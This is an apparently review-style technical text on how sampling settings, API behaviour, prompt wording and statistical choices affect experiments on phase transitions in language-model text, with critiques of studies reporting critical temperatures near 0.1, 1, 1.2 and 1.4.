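Besides temperature, two settings traditionally control sampling. Top-k restricts the choice of the next token to the k most probable ones. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p, and drops the rest. A newer setting, reasoning effort, controls how much a model writes to itself before it answers. In late 2026, three leading providers documented the following options:

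| Models | Temperature and top-p | Reasoning effort | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | no | no "none"; Sol has five levels, low to max | no |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | only at effort "none" | six levels, none to max | only at effort "none" |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only at effort "none" | includes "none" | only at effort "none" |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | no | five levels, default high | none listed |
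| Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon | deprecated | three levels, low to high | none in the parameter guide |
| Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Hydrogen | deprecated | four levels, low to xhigh | none in the parameter guide |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and the request for token probabilities unless the effort is "none". Where OpenAI's interface accepts these settings, temperature runs from 0 to 2, and the interface can return the probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens at each position. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values cause an error. Google deprecated the same three settings in July 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* give the thinking levels of the Gemini 4 models. An earlier version of Google Cloud's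 *Content generation parameters* described an option to return the log probability of each chosen token, but the current version omits it.

Some models accept a temperature setting but ignore it without returning an error. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore custom values for temperature, top-k and top-p, according to Google Cloud. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that temperature also has no effect on requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers. A temperature sweep on such a model draws every point from the same distribution, so it produces a flat line that can be mistaken for good evidence that there is no transition. To check whether the setting works, an experimenter can ask the model for a random number between 1 and 100 fifty times at the lowest temperature and fifty times at the highest. If the answers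 are equally varied, the setting probably does nothing.

Temperature experiments therefore need either a model that supports effort "none" or an open-weight model. For example, the hosting company EmpirioLabs accepts temperatures from 0 to 2 for Google's open-weight Gemma 4. Experimenters can still vary group size, cue strength and task difficulty, because they set these through the prompt or the program that runs the agents.

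Reasoning effort is a poor replacement for temperature as a control parameter. Its levels are ordered, but the distances between them are undefined, so (x − x_c) has no meaning and there is no exponent to fit. The number of tokens the model uses for reasoning is numerical, but the experimenter doesn't set it. On Claude Fable 5.2, the model determines when and how much to think, and effort only influences the depth. Anthropic's default effort is high for Claude Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so comparing the two without setting effort explicitly compares them at different levels.

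A limit on output length can produce an abrupt drop in scores. On Claude Fable 5.2, reasoning tokens count towards the limit, so a response can reach it before the model has written any of its answer. Suppose the limit is 4,000 tokens and the reasoning grows by 500 tokens with each level of difficulty. The model may answer well up to level 7 and return nothing from level 8 onwards, and a program that scores empty answers as wrong will report a collapse. The API returns the reason each response stopped. Recording it, and repeating the hardest levels with twice the limit, distinguishes truncation from a real loss of ability.

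### How cut-offs change a temperature curve

Suppose a model at T = 1 gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.3, while a thousand unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally. Under the softmax formula, raising each of these probabilities to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results gives the distribution at temperature T. At T = 2, A gets a weight of √0.6 = 0.77 and B gets 0.55. Each unsuitable token gets √0.0001 = 0.01, but the thousand together get 10. The probability of drawing an unsuitable token therefore rises from 0.1 to 10/11.3, or 0.88.

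A cut-off changes how this probability depends on temperature, and the order of the two operations matters:

| T | No cut-off | Top-k of 2 | Top-p of 0.95, then temperature | Temperature, then top-p of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00002 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 2.0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

With top-k set to 2, the model can never draw an unsuitable token, so any transition to incomprehensible text disappears. Temperature only changes the probabilities of the two remaining tokens, A and B, from 0.80 and 0.20 at T = 0.5 to 0.59 and 0.41 at T = 2.

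The last column has a different problem, a singularity created by the top-p cut-off. Below T ≈ 0.92, A and B together have a probability of at least 0.95, so top-p removes every other token and the value is exactly zero. Above that temperature, unsuitable tokens enter and the curve rises from a sharp corner. The corner appears even for a single token, with no interaction between tokens, whereas without a cut-off a singularity could appear only in the limit of long texts. An experimenter who plots the share of nonsense words against temperature would see a curve that is zero up to a critical value and positive beyond it, like an order parameter.

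Software differs in whether it applies the temperature or the top-p cut-off first. In an example from Google Cloud, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and top-p is 0.5. The model excludes C, then uses the temperature to choose between A and B. This order matches the fourth column, where the curve has no corner but rises more slowly than it would without a cut-off.

Top-p can still exclude tokens when left at its default. The default for Gemma 4 at EmpirioLabs is 0.95. For older Claude models, AWS's *Request and Response* lists a default of 0.999, with top-k disabled by default. In 2025, Anthropic let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either temperature or top-p in a request, but not both. An experiment on temperature should set top-p to 1 and disable top-k, and a study of an older dataset should at least establish what the cut-offs were.

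### Why equal temperatures are not equally random

Temperature divides the scores that a model assigns to tokens, and models differ in how far apart their scores are. If the two highest-scoring tokens differ by 2 in one model and by 4 in another, the first model picks the higher-scoring token with probability 0.88 at T = 1 and the second with probability 0.98. The second model needs T = 2 to reach 0.88. Post-training can widen or narrow the gaps, so two versions of the same model may behave differently at the same temperature.

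A critical temperature of 1 in one model and 1.4 in another is therefore no evidence of different physics, and two models that both change at 1 may have little in common. Critical exponents are easier to compare. Doubling all of a model's scores doubles the temperature at which each behaviour occurs, including T_c, so (T − T_c)/T_c and the exponent stay the same. Real models differ by more than a constant factor, but any smooth relation between two temperature scales is close to a straight line near the critical point if its slope there isn't zero, so the exponent is still unchanged.

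To compare models directly, one can match them on measured randomness instead of the temperature setting. If token probabilities are available, randomness can be measured by the entropy of the next token. Otherwise, one can use the share of pairs of runs that give the same answer. This share depends on the task, so it should be measured on prompts similar to those in the experiment but not taken from it.

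### Different answers at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different text even at a temperature of zero, where a model always takes the token with the highest score. Google Cloud warns that a small amount of variation remains at this setting.

The variation comes from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds 0.4 + 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Providers process several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on traffic and can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The scores then differ slightly, and if two tokens are nearly tied, a different one can come out on top, after which the texts diverge.

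Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines showed this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent the same question about Richard Feynman to an open Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, which all began with the same 102 tokens. After they rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same.

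Repeated runs at temperature zero are a bad way to estimate uncertainty, and ten runs per prompt are about as informative as one. The variation between runs depends on server load and on how often the most likely next tokens are nearly tied, and it has little to do with the probabilities the model assigns.

Temperature zero also turns gradual changes into jumps. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" with a single token, and the probability of "yes" rises smoothly from 0.1 to 0.9 as a cue in the prompt gets stronger. At T = 1, the share of "yes" answers rises just as smoothly. At T = 0, the answer is always "no" until the probability passes 0.5 and always "yes" afterwards. Multiple-choice grading creates a jump in the same way. A step that appears only at temperature zero is evidence about the sampling setting, so any claim of a sharp threshold in behaviour needs data from T = 1 or the provider's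 default.

Some interfaces accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. Google Cloud describes output with a fixed seed as mostly deterministic but does not guarantee it. A seed helps to reproduce a run, but it can distort experiments on groups of agents. If every agent gets the same prompt and seed, they may all make the same random draw and give the same answer. The group then appears to agree completely, although its members have not influenced one another.

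### Changes behind a fixed model name

Providers replace models often, and sometimes keep the old name working. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and deprecated it eight weeks later. According to Google's changelog, requests for gemini-3.7-flash have gone automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October. In March, Google had redirected the name gemini-3-pro-preview to version 3.1. According to a notice of 1 December in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google also plans automatic routing for Gemini 4 Argon, which it released on 13 October.

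Suppose a researcher tests groups of 10 and 100 agents on gemini-3.7-flash in September and groups of 1,000 in the second half of October. The program runs without errors, but any difference between the two versions of the model looks like an effect of group size. Running the conditions in random order avoids this, because a change in the model then affects all group sizes alike. Repeating one fixed prompt every day also helps detect such changes. With 200 runs of that prompt a day and a "yes" rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two days is 5 percentage points, so a shift of 10 points or more would stand out.

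The software between the user and the model can change as well. OpenRouter ignored its reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026, when it began passing the setting on. Measurements that span this date may contain a jump even if the provider changed nothing. Anthropic offers an option that sends requests declined by Claude Fable 5.2's safety filters to an older model. If the prompts become more provocative from one condition to the next, this option can switch models partway along the curve.

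Companies that host open-weight models may alter the weights, often by quantization, which stores them with fewer digits to save memory. Li cites a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues that compared the output of 31 Llama endpoints (the addresses at which hosts offer the model) with that of Meta's original weights. With only about 10 samples per prompt, the study found differences at 11 of the 31 endpoints. It may still have missed some alterations, because in another study Li cites, by Cai and colleagues, statistical tests on text output detected quantization only about 50% of the time. Data combined from several hosts may therefore come from different models. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the weights themselves, or at least keep any alteration constant by using one host for the whole experiment.

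### Prompt wording and the scoring of answers

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar and colleagues, 2023) measured how accuracy changes when a prompt keeps its content but differs in details of format such as separators, spacing and capital letters. For Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, accuracy on the same task differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were still sensitive to format. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so no single format gives a fair comparison between models.

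Llama 2 is now far behind current models, and later work disputes how much of this sensitivity comes from the models themselves. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested four open and three closed models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks, and scored the answers in two ways. The usual method applies fixed rules, such as looking for the expected string, and fails if a model writes "the second option" where the program expects "B". In the other method, another language model judged whether the answer meant the same as the correct one. Under fixed rules, the ranking of the four open models changed a great deal from template to template, with an average rank correlation of 0.31. With the model judge, the correlation rose to 0.92. The judges also agreed closely with human annotators.

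This is a convincing explanation for much of the variation. It can also create a threshold, as with the Qwen runs that failed on format. Scores from a string-matching program jump at the size where models begin to follow the requested format, regardless of what they know about the questions.

The rank correlation is less informative about thresholds. Two rankings of four models have a correlation of 1 if they are identical and 0.8 if two neighbours are swapped, so 0.92 corresponds to a swap in about two comparisons out of five. But a template could lower every model's accuracy by 20 points without affecting the ranking. A stable ranking therefore doesn't show whether the midpoint and steepness of the curve change with the template, which someone looking for a critical point needs to know.

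Scores from model judges also depend on how the judge is prompted. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) changed the order of the scoring instructions, the labels of the scores and the reference answer, using data derived from four benchmarks, and all three changes shifted the scores. Listing the scores from highest to lowest, using letters or Roman numerals as labels, and including a reference answer with full marks made the judges more reliable. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this sensitivity. A judge is also a served model, so its provider may replace it in the middle of a study.

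Researchers studying transitions can usually avoid using a judge model by choosing tasks whose answers a program can recognise in any phrasing, such as a number or a name. If a judge is necessary, the same version with the same prompt should score every condition after all the data has been collected. Human checks are most useful near the supposed threshold, where the answers are mixed and a small bias in the judge moves the curve most.

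The same wording can affect model versions differently. Claude Fable 5.1 usually follows an instruction to answer without thinking first, but Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.2 still thinks when given this instruction at medium effort and above. Running the same prompt on both versions at those effort levels therefore means comparing a model that usually doesn't reason with one that does.

### The order and labels of the options

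Many experiments ask a model to choose between labelled options, and models tend to favour certain labels. Zheng and colleagues (2023) studied 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* and attributed most of this bias to a preference for particular letters, such as A, regardless of the options' content.

Such a preference moves the threshold. Suppose the evidence x in the prompt favours one of two options, and the model chooses that option with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(x + b))) when it is labelled A and 1/(1 + exp(−(x − b))) when it is labelled B. With b = 2, the midpoint is at x = −2 when the option is labelled A and at x = +2 when it is labelled B. An experimenter who always gives the option the same label gets a threshold that is off by 2 and cannot detect the error.

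Randomising the order corrects the midpoint but flattens the curve. The average of the two curves is centred on zero, but its width from 10% to 90% is 6.8, compared with 4.4 for either curve alone. A better method is to use both orders equally often and fit a separate midpoint for each, which keeps the width correct. Half the distance between the midpoints then estimates b. Swapping opinion labels in experiments with agents serves the same purpose.

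### Standard errors for related answers

With 1,000 independent answers, a share of "yes" answers near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. But 1,000 answers usually come from a smaller number of questions, each asked several times, and answers to the same question resemble each other. If ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same question and k is the number of runs per question, the variance is larger by a factor of

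1 + (k − 1)ρ.

With 100 questions, 10 runs each and ρ = 0.6, this factor is 6.4. The standard error is 4.0 points, and the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 156 independent ones. Even infinitely many runs per question would only reduce the standard error to 3.9 points. Adding questions is more effective, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

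These figures apply to statements about questions in general. A comparison between two values of the control parameter can use the same questions at both. An easier-than-average question then raises both results, and most of its effect cancels in the difference. The standard error should therefore be calculated from the differences on each question. This pairing can greatly reduce the number of questions needed to measure the steepness of a curve.

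Prompt wording is a second source of correlation, because a badly phrased prompt affects every answer to it. Suppose accuracy varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 8 points. An experiment with one wording then has an additional error of 8 points that more questions or runs can't reduce and that researchers can't detect from its data. With five wordings, the error falls to 3.6 points, but because five values also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, the 95% interval is about ±10 points.

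A mixed model handles questions and wordings together. For a yes-or-no answer with probability P, it takes the form

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + bx + u_q + v_w,

where x is the control parameter. The numbers a and b are the same for all answers. Each question q has its own shift u_q, and each wording w its own shift v_w. The model treats these shifts as random draws from bell curves centred on zero and estimates how wide the bell curves are. It thereby regards the tested wordings as a sample of the many one could have used, and its error bars for a and b apply to wordings in general. The midpoint for wording w, on a question of average difficulty, lies at x = −(a + v_w)/b.

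Adding a term s_w x to the model lets the steepness vary between wordings as well. If the experiment includes several system sizes N, the model can also have a separate steepness b for each size. The fit can then test whether b keeps growing with N, as a transition requires, while accounting for the wordings.

Estimating how much the midpoint varies between prompt wordings takes more than a few wordings. With three, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the midpoints runs from 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate, even if each midpoint is known exactly. With ten, it runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times.

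### How averaging over prompts hides a threshold

Suppose a group's decision switches from "no" to "yes" as a cue x gets stronger, and with any given wording the switch becomes sharper in larger groups: the 10% to 90% width is 4/√N. The midpoint depends on the wording and varies with a standard deviation of 0.8, whatever the group size. If an experimenter uses many wordings and averages all the answers at each x, the spread of the midpoints adds to the width. For bell-shaped spreads, the calculation is the same as for errors in estimated model size, and the midpoints contribute a width of 2.56 × 0.8 = 2.05:

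| N | Width with one wording | Width of the average over wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.26 | 2.41 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 2.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 2.05 |

With a single wording, the width shrinks tenfold between N = 10 and N = 1,000, which gives an exponent of 0.5. When results are averaged over wordings, the width shrinks by only 15%, which gives an exponent of 0.03, and most people would conclude that the change is a crossover. Averaging over questions with different thresholds has the same effect.

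Using only one wording doesn't solve the problem, because its curve may be unusually steep. Suppose the true width does not depend on N, but varies between wordings so that about two thirds of them lie within a factor of 1.65 of the typical width. Among ten such wordings, the steepest curve typically has less than half the typical width. If a researcher uses one ordinary wording for the smallest groups, then tries ten for the largest and keeps the one with the steepest curve, the width seems to shrink by a factor of 2.2. Between N = 10 and N = 1,000, this selection alone produces an apparent exponent of 0.17.

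Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing the wordings before seeing any results, using the same ones at every size N and fitting a curve to each. They can then align the curves at their midpoints and average them, without rescaling the widths. If the widths shrink as N grows for nearly all the wordings, the sharpening is real even when the midpoints are far apart, but if they shrink for only one wording in ten, the result applies only to that wording.

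## Sampling temperature and the statistics of generated text

Language models tend to repeat themselves at low sampling temperatures, and they write nonsense at high ones. Researchers have not settled whether a phase transition separates the two regimes. Different groups have placed such a transition at temperatures of about 0.1, 1, 1.2 and 1.4.

In an early study, *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts*, Lippi, Montemurro and colleagues (2018) measured word frequencies in text generated by an LSTM, an older type of neural network, at temperatures from 0.1 to 3.0. The frequency of words falls roughly as a power of their rank (Zipf's law), and the exponent for the generated text matched that of Dickens at a temperature between 0.8 and 0.9. The exponent varies smoothly with temperature, so this match is not evidence of a phase transition. Word frequencies also ignore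 word order, so later studies measured how words at different positions depend on each other.

### Part-of-speech correlations near a temperature of 1

Nakaishi and colleagues published their study in 2024, using mainly OpenAI's GPT-2 (124 million parameters), and revised it in June 2026, using mainly Pythia (160 million). The models generated text from an empty prompt, without top-k or top-p sampling, and a program labelled each word with its part of speech. For GPT-2, the researchers generated 320,000 texts per temperature, about half of which were long enough to use.

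The correlation between two positions is the probability that both hold a proper noun, minus the product of the two separate probabilities. At a sampling temperature of T = 0.3, the correlation in GPT-2's texts levelled off at a positive value as the positions moved apart. At T = 1, it fell as a power of their separation. At T = 1.7, the decay also looked like a power law, but the correlation was weaker later in the text. The shape of the decay alone therefore didn't identify a critical temperature.

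The sum of C over all pairs of positions, divided by the text length N, does better. This integrated correlation, τ, equals N times the variance of the share of proper nouns. There are three possibilities:

- If C levels off at a positive value, τ grows in proportion to N.
- If C falls as the separation to the power −a, with a below 1, τ grows as N^(1−a).
- If C falls fast enough, τ stops growing.

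Near T = 1 the exponent a was about 0.2, so τ should grow as N^0.8. Between 128 and 1,024 words, τ would then increase by a factor of 5.3, compared with a factor of 8 if it grew in proportion to N and no increase if it did not depend on N.

Below a temperature of about 1, τ kept growing with text length, even for the longest texts, and above it τ levelled off. The same happened in Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and in models trained on Chinese, French, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. It also happened when Nakaishi and colleagues replaced the parts of speech with a simple two-way classification based on characters.

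They found a second sign of a phase transition in how the share of proper nouns changes as a text goes on. In GPT-2's texts, the share usually settled within 100 words, at about 0.1 at low temperatures and 0.4 at high ones, but it took much longer between T = 0.9 and 1.2. Physical systems also settle slowly near a critical point.

This is the best evidence for a temperature transition, because Nakaishi and colleagues (2024) varied the system size and found that τ grows differently on the two sides. But their texts are short enough that the same pattern could appear without a singularity. If the model's memory of earlier words lasted several thousand words at T = 1 and shortened smoothly as the temperature rose, then up to N = 1,024, τ would grow at T = 1 and level off at higher temperatures, as observed. They left estimating a full set of critical exponents to future work.

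They also compared the generated texts with the Pile, Pythia's training data. Its correlations fall with the same exponent of about 0.2, and its τ grows at a similar rate. This agreement is weaker evidence for a transition at T = 1 than it seems, because training adjusts a model to reproduce its training text at that temperature. A good model should therefore show the same correlations there whether or not a transition exists. The behaviour on either side of T = 1 is more informative.

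Mixing different kinds of text can also make τ grow with N. Suppose the words within each text are independent, but the share of proper nouns varies between texts, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Then τ = 0.089 + 0.0009N, which rises from 0.20 at N = 128 to 1.01 at N = 1,024. A power law through these two values has an exponent of 0.77, close to the 0.8 expected at the critical point. In this null model, C doesn't depend on separation, so ruling it out requires plotting C as well as τ.

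The ordered phase consists mostly of loops. At T = 0.6, one Pythia text kept repeating "The number of schools in the United States". Newer models loop less. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) counted answers that ran on until they hit the length limit. With inputs of 32,000 tokens, most models produced almost none at any temperature from 0 to 1. Such answers were more common with longer inputs, and in 8 of the 10 affected models they became steadily rarer as the temperature rose. These were replies to questions rather than free text, but they suggest that loops in small GPT-2-type models are a poor guide to what current models do at the same length.

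### Embedding measurements and peaks at 1.2 and 1.4

Two other groups replaced parts of speech with token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. Sun and Haghighat treat these embeddings as the spins of an O(N) model, which describes a magnet whose spins can point in any direction in a many-dimensional space. Attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier ones, takes the place of the interaction between spins. They keep only the strong attention links between tokens and imagine the tokens arranged in a d-dimensional space where linked tokens are neighbours.

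Their energy for a text of L tokens is

E = (1/L) × (sum of t_σ · t_τ over all positions σ and τ),

where t_σ is the embedding of the token at position σ. This sum equals L² times the squared length of the average embedding, so it can't be negative. Since the reported energies reach a maximum of about −4, the formula is presumably missing a minus sign. With the sign restored, the energy is low when the tokens of a text have similar embeddings.

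Sun and Haghighat gave Wikipedia text as prompts to six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and had them write 1,024 tokens. In all six, the energy rose with temperature up to about T = 1.2. They fitted the slope of the energy below this point with (T_c − T)^(−α′) and got values of α′ between 0.49 and 0.62. The theory of the O(N) model turns these into dimensions through

d = 2(2 − α′)/(1 − α′),

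which gives 5.9 to 7.3. This conversion assumes that the O(N) model applies. Any α′ between 0 and 1 produces some dimension above 4, so obtaining a value near 6 does not test the theory. The study also used only one text length, and can't show whether the bend at 1.2 sharpens in longer texts.

Sun and Haghighat claim a change at 7 billion parameters because the energy above T = 1.2 falls again in the smaller models but not in the larger ones. They conclude that small models can't tell that they are writing nonsense. But at very high temperatures every token is a random draw from the vocabulary, so the energy depends only on the table of embeddings, not on what the model recognises. Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters use the same table for reading and predicting tokens, while those with 7 billion or more have two separate tables, and this difference is a more likely explanation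 than an emergent ability.

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling*, used the newer Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with extended reasoning switched off. They generated 1,000 texts of 300 tokens at each temperature. Their susceptibility is

χ = L × (average squared length of t̄ − squared length of the average t̄),

where t̄ is the average embedding of one text. It is closely related to Sun and Haghighat's energy, but subtracts the part that all texts have in common. It peaked near T = 1.4 in every model, and the peak was higher in larger ones. On both sides, Ruan and colleagues fitted a power law |T − T_c|^(−γ) with γ ≈ 0.1.

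The paper presents two further signs of a transition. The average embedding of all the texts, which it uses as the order parameter, changed direction sharply near the peak. The estimated number of independent directions in which the texts varied reached a minimum between T = 1.3 and 1.5. Both quantities come from the same embeddings as χ, so they are less independent than the paper suggests.

The curves for different models and prompts did not collapse onto one another. Ruan and colleagues suggest that model size and type of prompt act as different external fields. If so, this counts against a critical point, because a nonzero field turns a magnet's continuous transition into a crossover. They also report that the susceptibility curve converged as texts grew from 100 to 300 tokens, and treat this as evidence of a stable result. But at a critical point, the peak should keep growing with text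 length. This growth could be too small to notice. If γ/ν were 0.1, tripling the length would raise the peak by only 12%.

### What an exponent of 0.1 can establish

With γ = 0.1, the susceptibility changes by a factor of 10^0.1 = 1.26 when the distance from the critical point changes tenfold. A temperature sweep seldom covers more than about a tenfold range of distances, because the position of the peak is uncertain at distances below 0.02 and the behaviour may no longer be critical above about 0.2. The evidence for a power law must then come from the shape of a 26% rise in susceptibility.

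Other formulas fit such a small rise equally well. Suppose χ is 1.26 at a distance of 0.02 and 1.00 at 0.2. Halfway between on a logarithmic axis, a power law gives 1.122 and a logarithm gives 1.129. For a quantity that follows a bell curve, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from n texts is √(2/n), or 4.5% for 1,000 texts. Separating the two formulas by two standard errors would take nearly 200,000 texts at the middle temperature alone. (The embedding has many components, which reduces the error somewhat if they vary independently.)

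Even a process without interactions can produce this exponent. In the earlier example of top-p and top-k, two suitable tokens had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 at T = 1, and a thousand unsuitable ones shared the remaining 0.1. Suppose a text consists of independent draws from this distribution, and let p be the probability of an unsuitable token. The susceptibility for the share of unsuitable tokens is p(1 − p) at every text length. It has a smooth peak where p = ½, which happens at T = 1.35:

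| Temperature | Distance from the peak | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.20 below | 0.188 |
| 1.33 | 0.02 below | 0.249 |
| 1.37 | 0.02 above | 0.250 |
| 1.55 | 0.20 above | 0.214 |

A power law through each pair of values has an exponent of 0.12 below the peak and 0.07 above it. The made-up probabilities determine the peak's location, so its closeness to 1.4 is a coincidence. But a peak with an effective exponent of about 0.1 on both sides can occur without a transition. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, ran a real control of this type and found a similar temperature peak in a model that draws words by frequency alone. They therefore called their peak a crossover.

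To make a stronger case, Ruan and colleagues would need to show that the peak rises and narrows as texts get longer, and that a power law fitted to shorter texts predicts the longest ones better than a smooth peak does.

### Freezing near a temperature of 0.1

The transition reported at the lowest temperature comes from *Study of the possibility of phase transitions in LLMs*, Sebastián Bahamondes's 2023 project at a summer school run by the software company Wolfram. According to Kühn and Rosenow, he studied correlations between tokens and between embeddings in GPT-2's output, and reported that the model becomes deterministic below a temperature of about 0.1. Nakaishi and colleagues object that he did not examine how the correlations depend on separation or what happens in the limit of long texts. They consider his transition distinct from theirs.

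The statistics of the generated text must change somewhere between T = 0 and T = 0.3. At T = 0, all texts from the same starting point are identical, so their variance is zero, whereas at T = 0.3 they differ and τ grows with length. Nakaishi and colleagues could not locate the change because fluctuations at such low temperatures were too small to measure.

A simple calculation suggests that the freezing temperature depends on text length. At low temperature T, a model departs from its most likely text mainly where the two highest scores are nearly tied. Suppose the gap between them is smaller than x at a fraction 0.1x of all positions. Averaged over positions, the probability of choosing the second token is then 0.1 × ln 2 × T, or about 0.07T. As the temperature rises, a text of L tokens therefore first departs from the most likely text at around T = 14/L, which is 0.14 for 100 tokens and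 0.014 for 1,000. Under this assumption, the freezing temperature goes to zero as texts get longer, so there is no transition at any positive temperature. Repeating Bahamondes's measurements at several lengths would show whether GPT-2 behaves this way.

### Whether the reports describe one transition

| Study | Models | Measured quantity | Reported temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahamondes | GPT-2 | correlations between tokens and between embeddings | about 0.1 |
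| Nakaishi and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia | variance of the share of proper nouns | about 1 |
| Sun and Haghighat | Qwen2.5 | similarity of the embeddings within a text | about 1.2 |
| Ruan and colleagues | Qwen3 | variance of a text's average embedding | about 1.4 |

The temperatures 1, 1.2 and 1.4 are not enough to tell whether the transitions are the same, because the same temperature setting produces different amounts of randomness in different models. In finite systems, different quantities can also peak at different temperatures even when they share a critical point.

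The exponents are a better basis for comparison. The three published values (0.2, about 0.55 and 0.1) describe different quantities and need not be equal, but scaling theory relates them. At the critical point, χ grows with text length L as L^(γ/ν), and Nakaishi and colleagues' measurements give a γ/ν of about 0.8. If the γ of 0.1 belonged to the same transition, ν would be 0.125, and the transition's width would shrink as L^(−8), or 256-fold each time the text length doubled. Even a discontinuous transition in a one-dimensional system narrows only as 1/L. So if proper nouns and embeddings measure the same kind of order, the 0.8 for γ/ν and the 0.1 for γ cannot both be true critical values for the same transition.

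Based on the table, I think the freezing at 0.1 is a separate effect and the other three studies all observed the change from coherent text to nonsense.

Only the part-of-speech data provide evidence on whether that change is singular. The direct test is to compute all these quantities on the same texts from the same model, at several lengths, and see whether their peaks and crossings move towards one temperature.

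### How a tree produces power laws at every temperature

Power-law correlations are common in written language and also appear at critical points. They may not mean that language models write natural text because they operate near a critical point, since Henry Lin and Max Tegmark offered another explanation in 2017. In a grammar that builds sentences as trees by repeated branching, two words are related through their nearest common ancestor. If each word or phrase on the tree depends only on the one above it, the correlation between two words shrinks by a constant factor q with every step along the path that connects them, so it is q^Δ for a path of Δ steps.

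In a balanced binary tree, words at a separation r have a common ancestor about log₂ r levels up, so the path has about 2 log₂ r steps. The correlation is then

q^(2 log₂ r) = r^(−a), with a = −2 log₂ q.

The decay follows a power law for every q between 0 and 1. Raising the temperature lowers q and makes the decay steeper, but the power law does not require a special temperature.

Kühn and Rosenow tested in October 2026 whether this still holds when temperature is applied the way language models apply it. Their artificial language has 16 symbols. One symbol at the top of a tree produces two symbols, each of these produces two more, and after ten rounds the resulting 1,024 symbols form the text. Each symbol can produce 16 of the 256 possible pairs, and no two symbols share a pair. The probabilities of these pairs are random and very unequal. If the random numbers underlying two pairs differ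 by one standard deviation, one pair is about 150 times as probable as the other.

Because the grammar is known, an algorithm called belief propagation can compute the exact probability of each next symbol given all earlier ones. Kühn and Rosenow applied the sampling temperature to these probabilities and drew the text one symbol at a time, as a language model does. The resulting text is what a model that had learned its language perfectly would generate, so errors of training or architecture can't affect it.

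They generated 20 million texts per temperature and measured the mutual information between the last symbol and each earlier one. Mutual information is the number of bits one symbol reveals about another. It fell as a power of the distance between the symbols at all temperatures tested, and the exponent rose smoothly with temperature. The mutual information neither levelled off at a positive value, as in an ordered phase, nor switched to exponential decay, as in a disordered one. Additional runs with three independent draws of the random rules showed the same behaviour.

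Kühn and Rosenow also tried grammars that forbid most combinations of symbols. A forbidden combination has probability zero at any temperature, so correlations persisted at high temperatures and the exponent stopped rising. When they gave the forbidden combinations a total probability of 10%, high temperatures weakened the correlations again, but there was still no sharp change.

The strength of the evidence for a power law varies with temperature. At T = 1 and above, the typical error of the power-law fit was about a tenth of that of an exponential fit, but at the lowest temperatures it was about 80%, so the power law fit only slightly better. At high temperatures, though, the mutual information soon fell below what 20 million texts can resolve, sometimes leaving only three points for the fit.

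**Why this doesn't refute the results on trained models.** Kühn and Rosenow say themselves that their grammar does not rule out a transition in real models, which have richer dependencies. There is another reason, which is that Nakaishi and colleagues rely on the integrated correlation and not on the shape of the decay. The two can behave differently even on a tree. Take two symbols instead of 16, and let each child be the same as its parent with a fixed probability. The correlations and τ can then be calculated exactly:

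| Probability that a child matches its parent | Correlation at separation r | τ for 128 symbols | τ for 1,024 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | r^(−0.30) | 38 | 162 |
| 90% | r^(−0.64) | 12 | 26 |
| 85.4% | r^(−1) | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 80% | r^(−1.47) | 2.2 | 2.2 |

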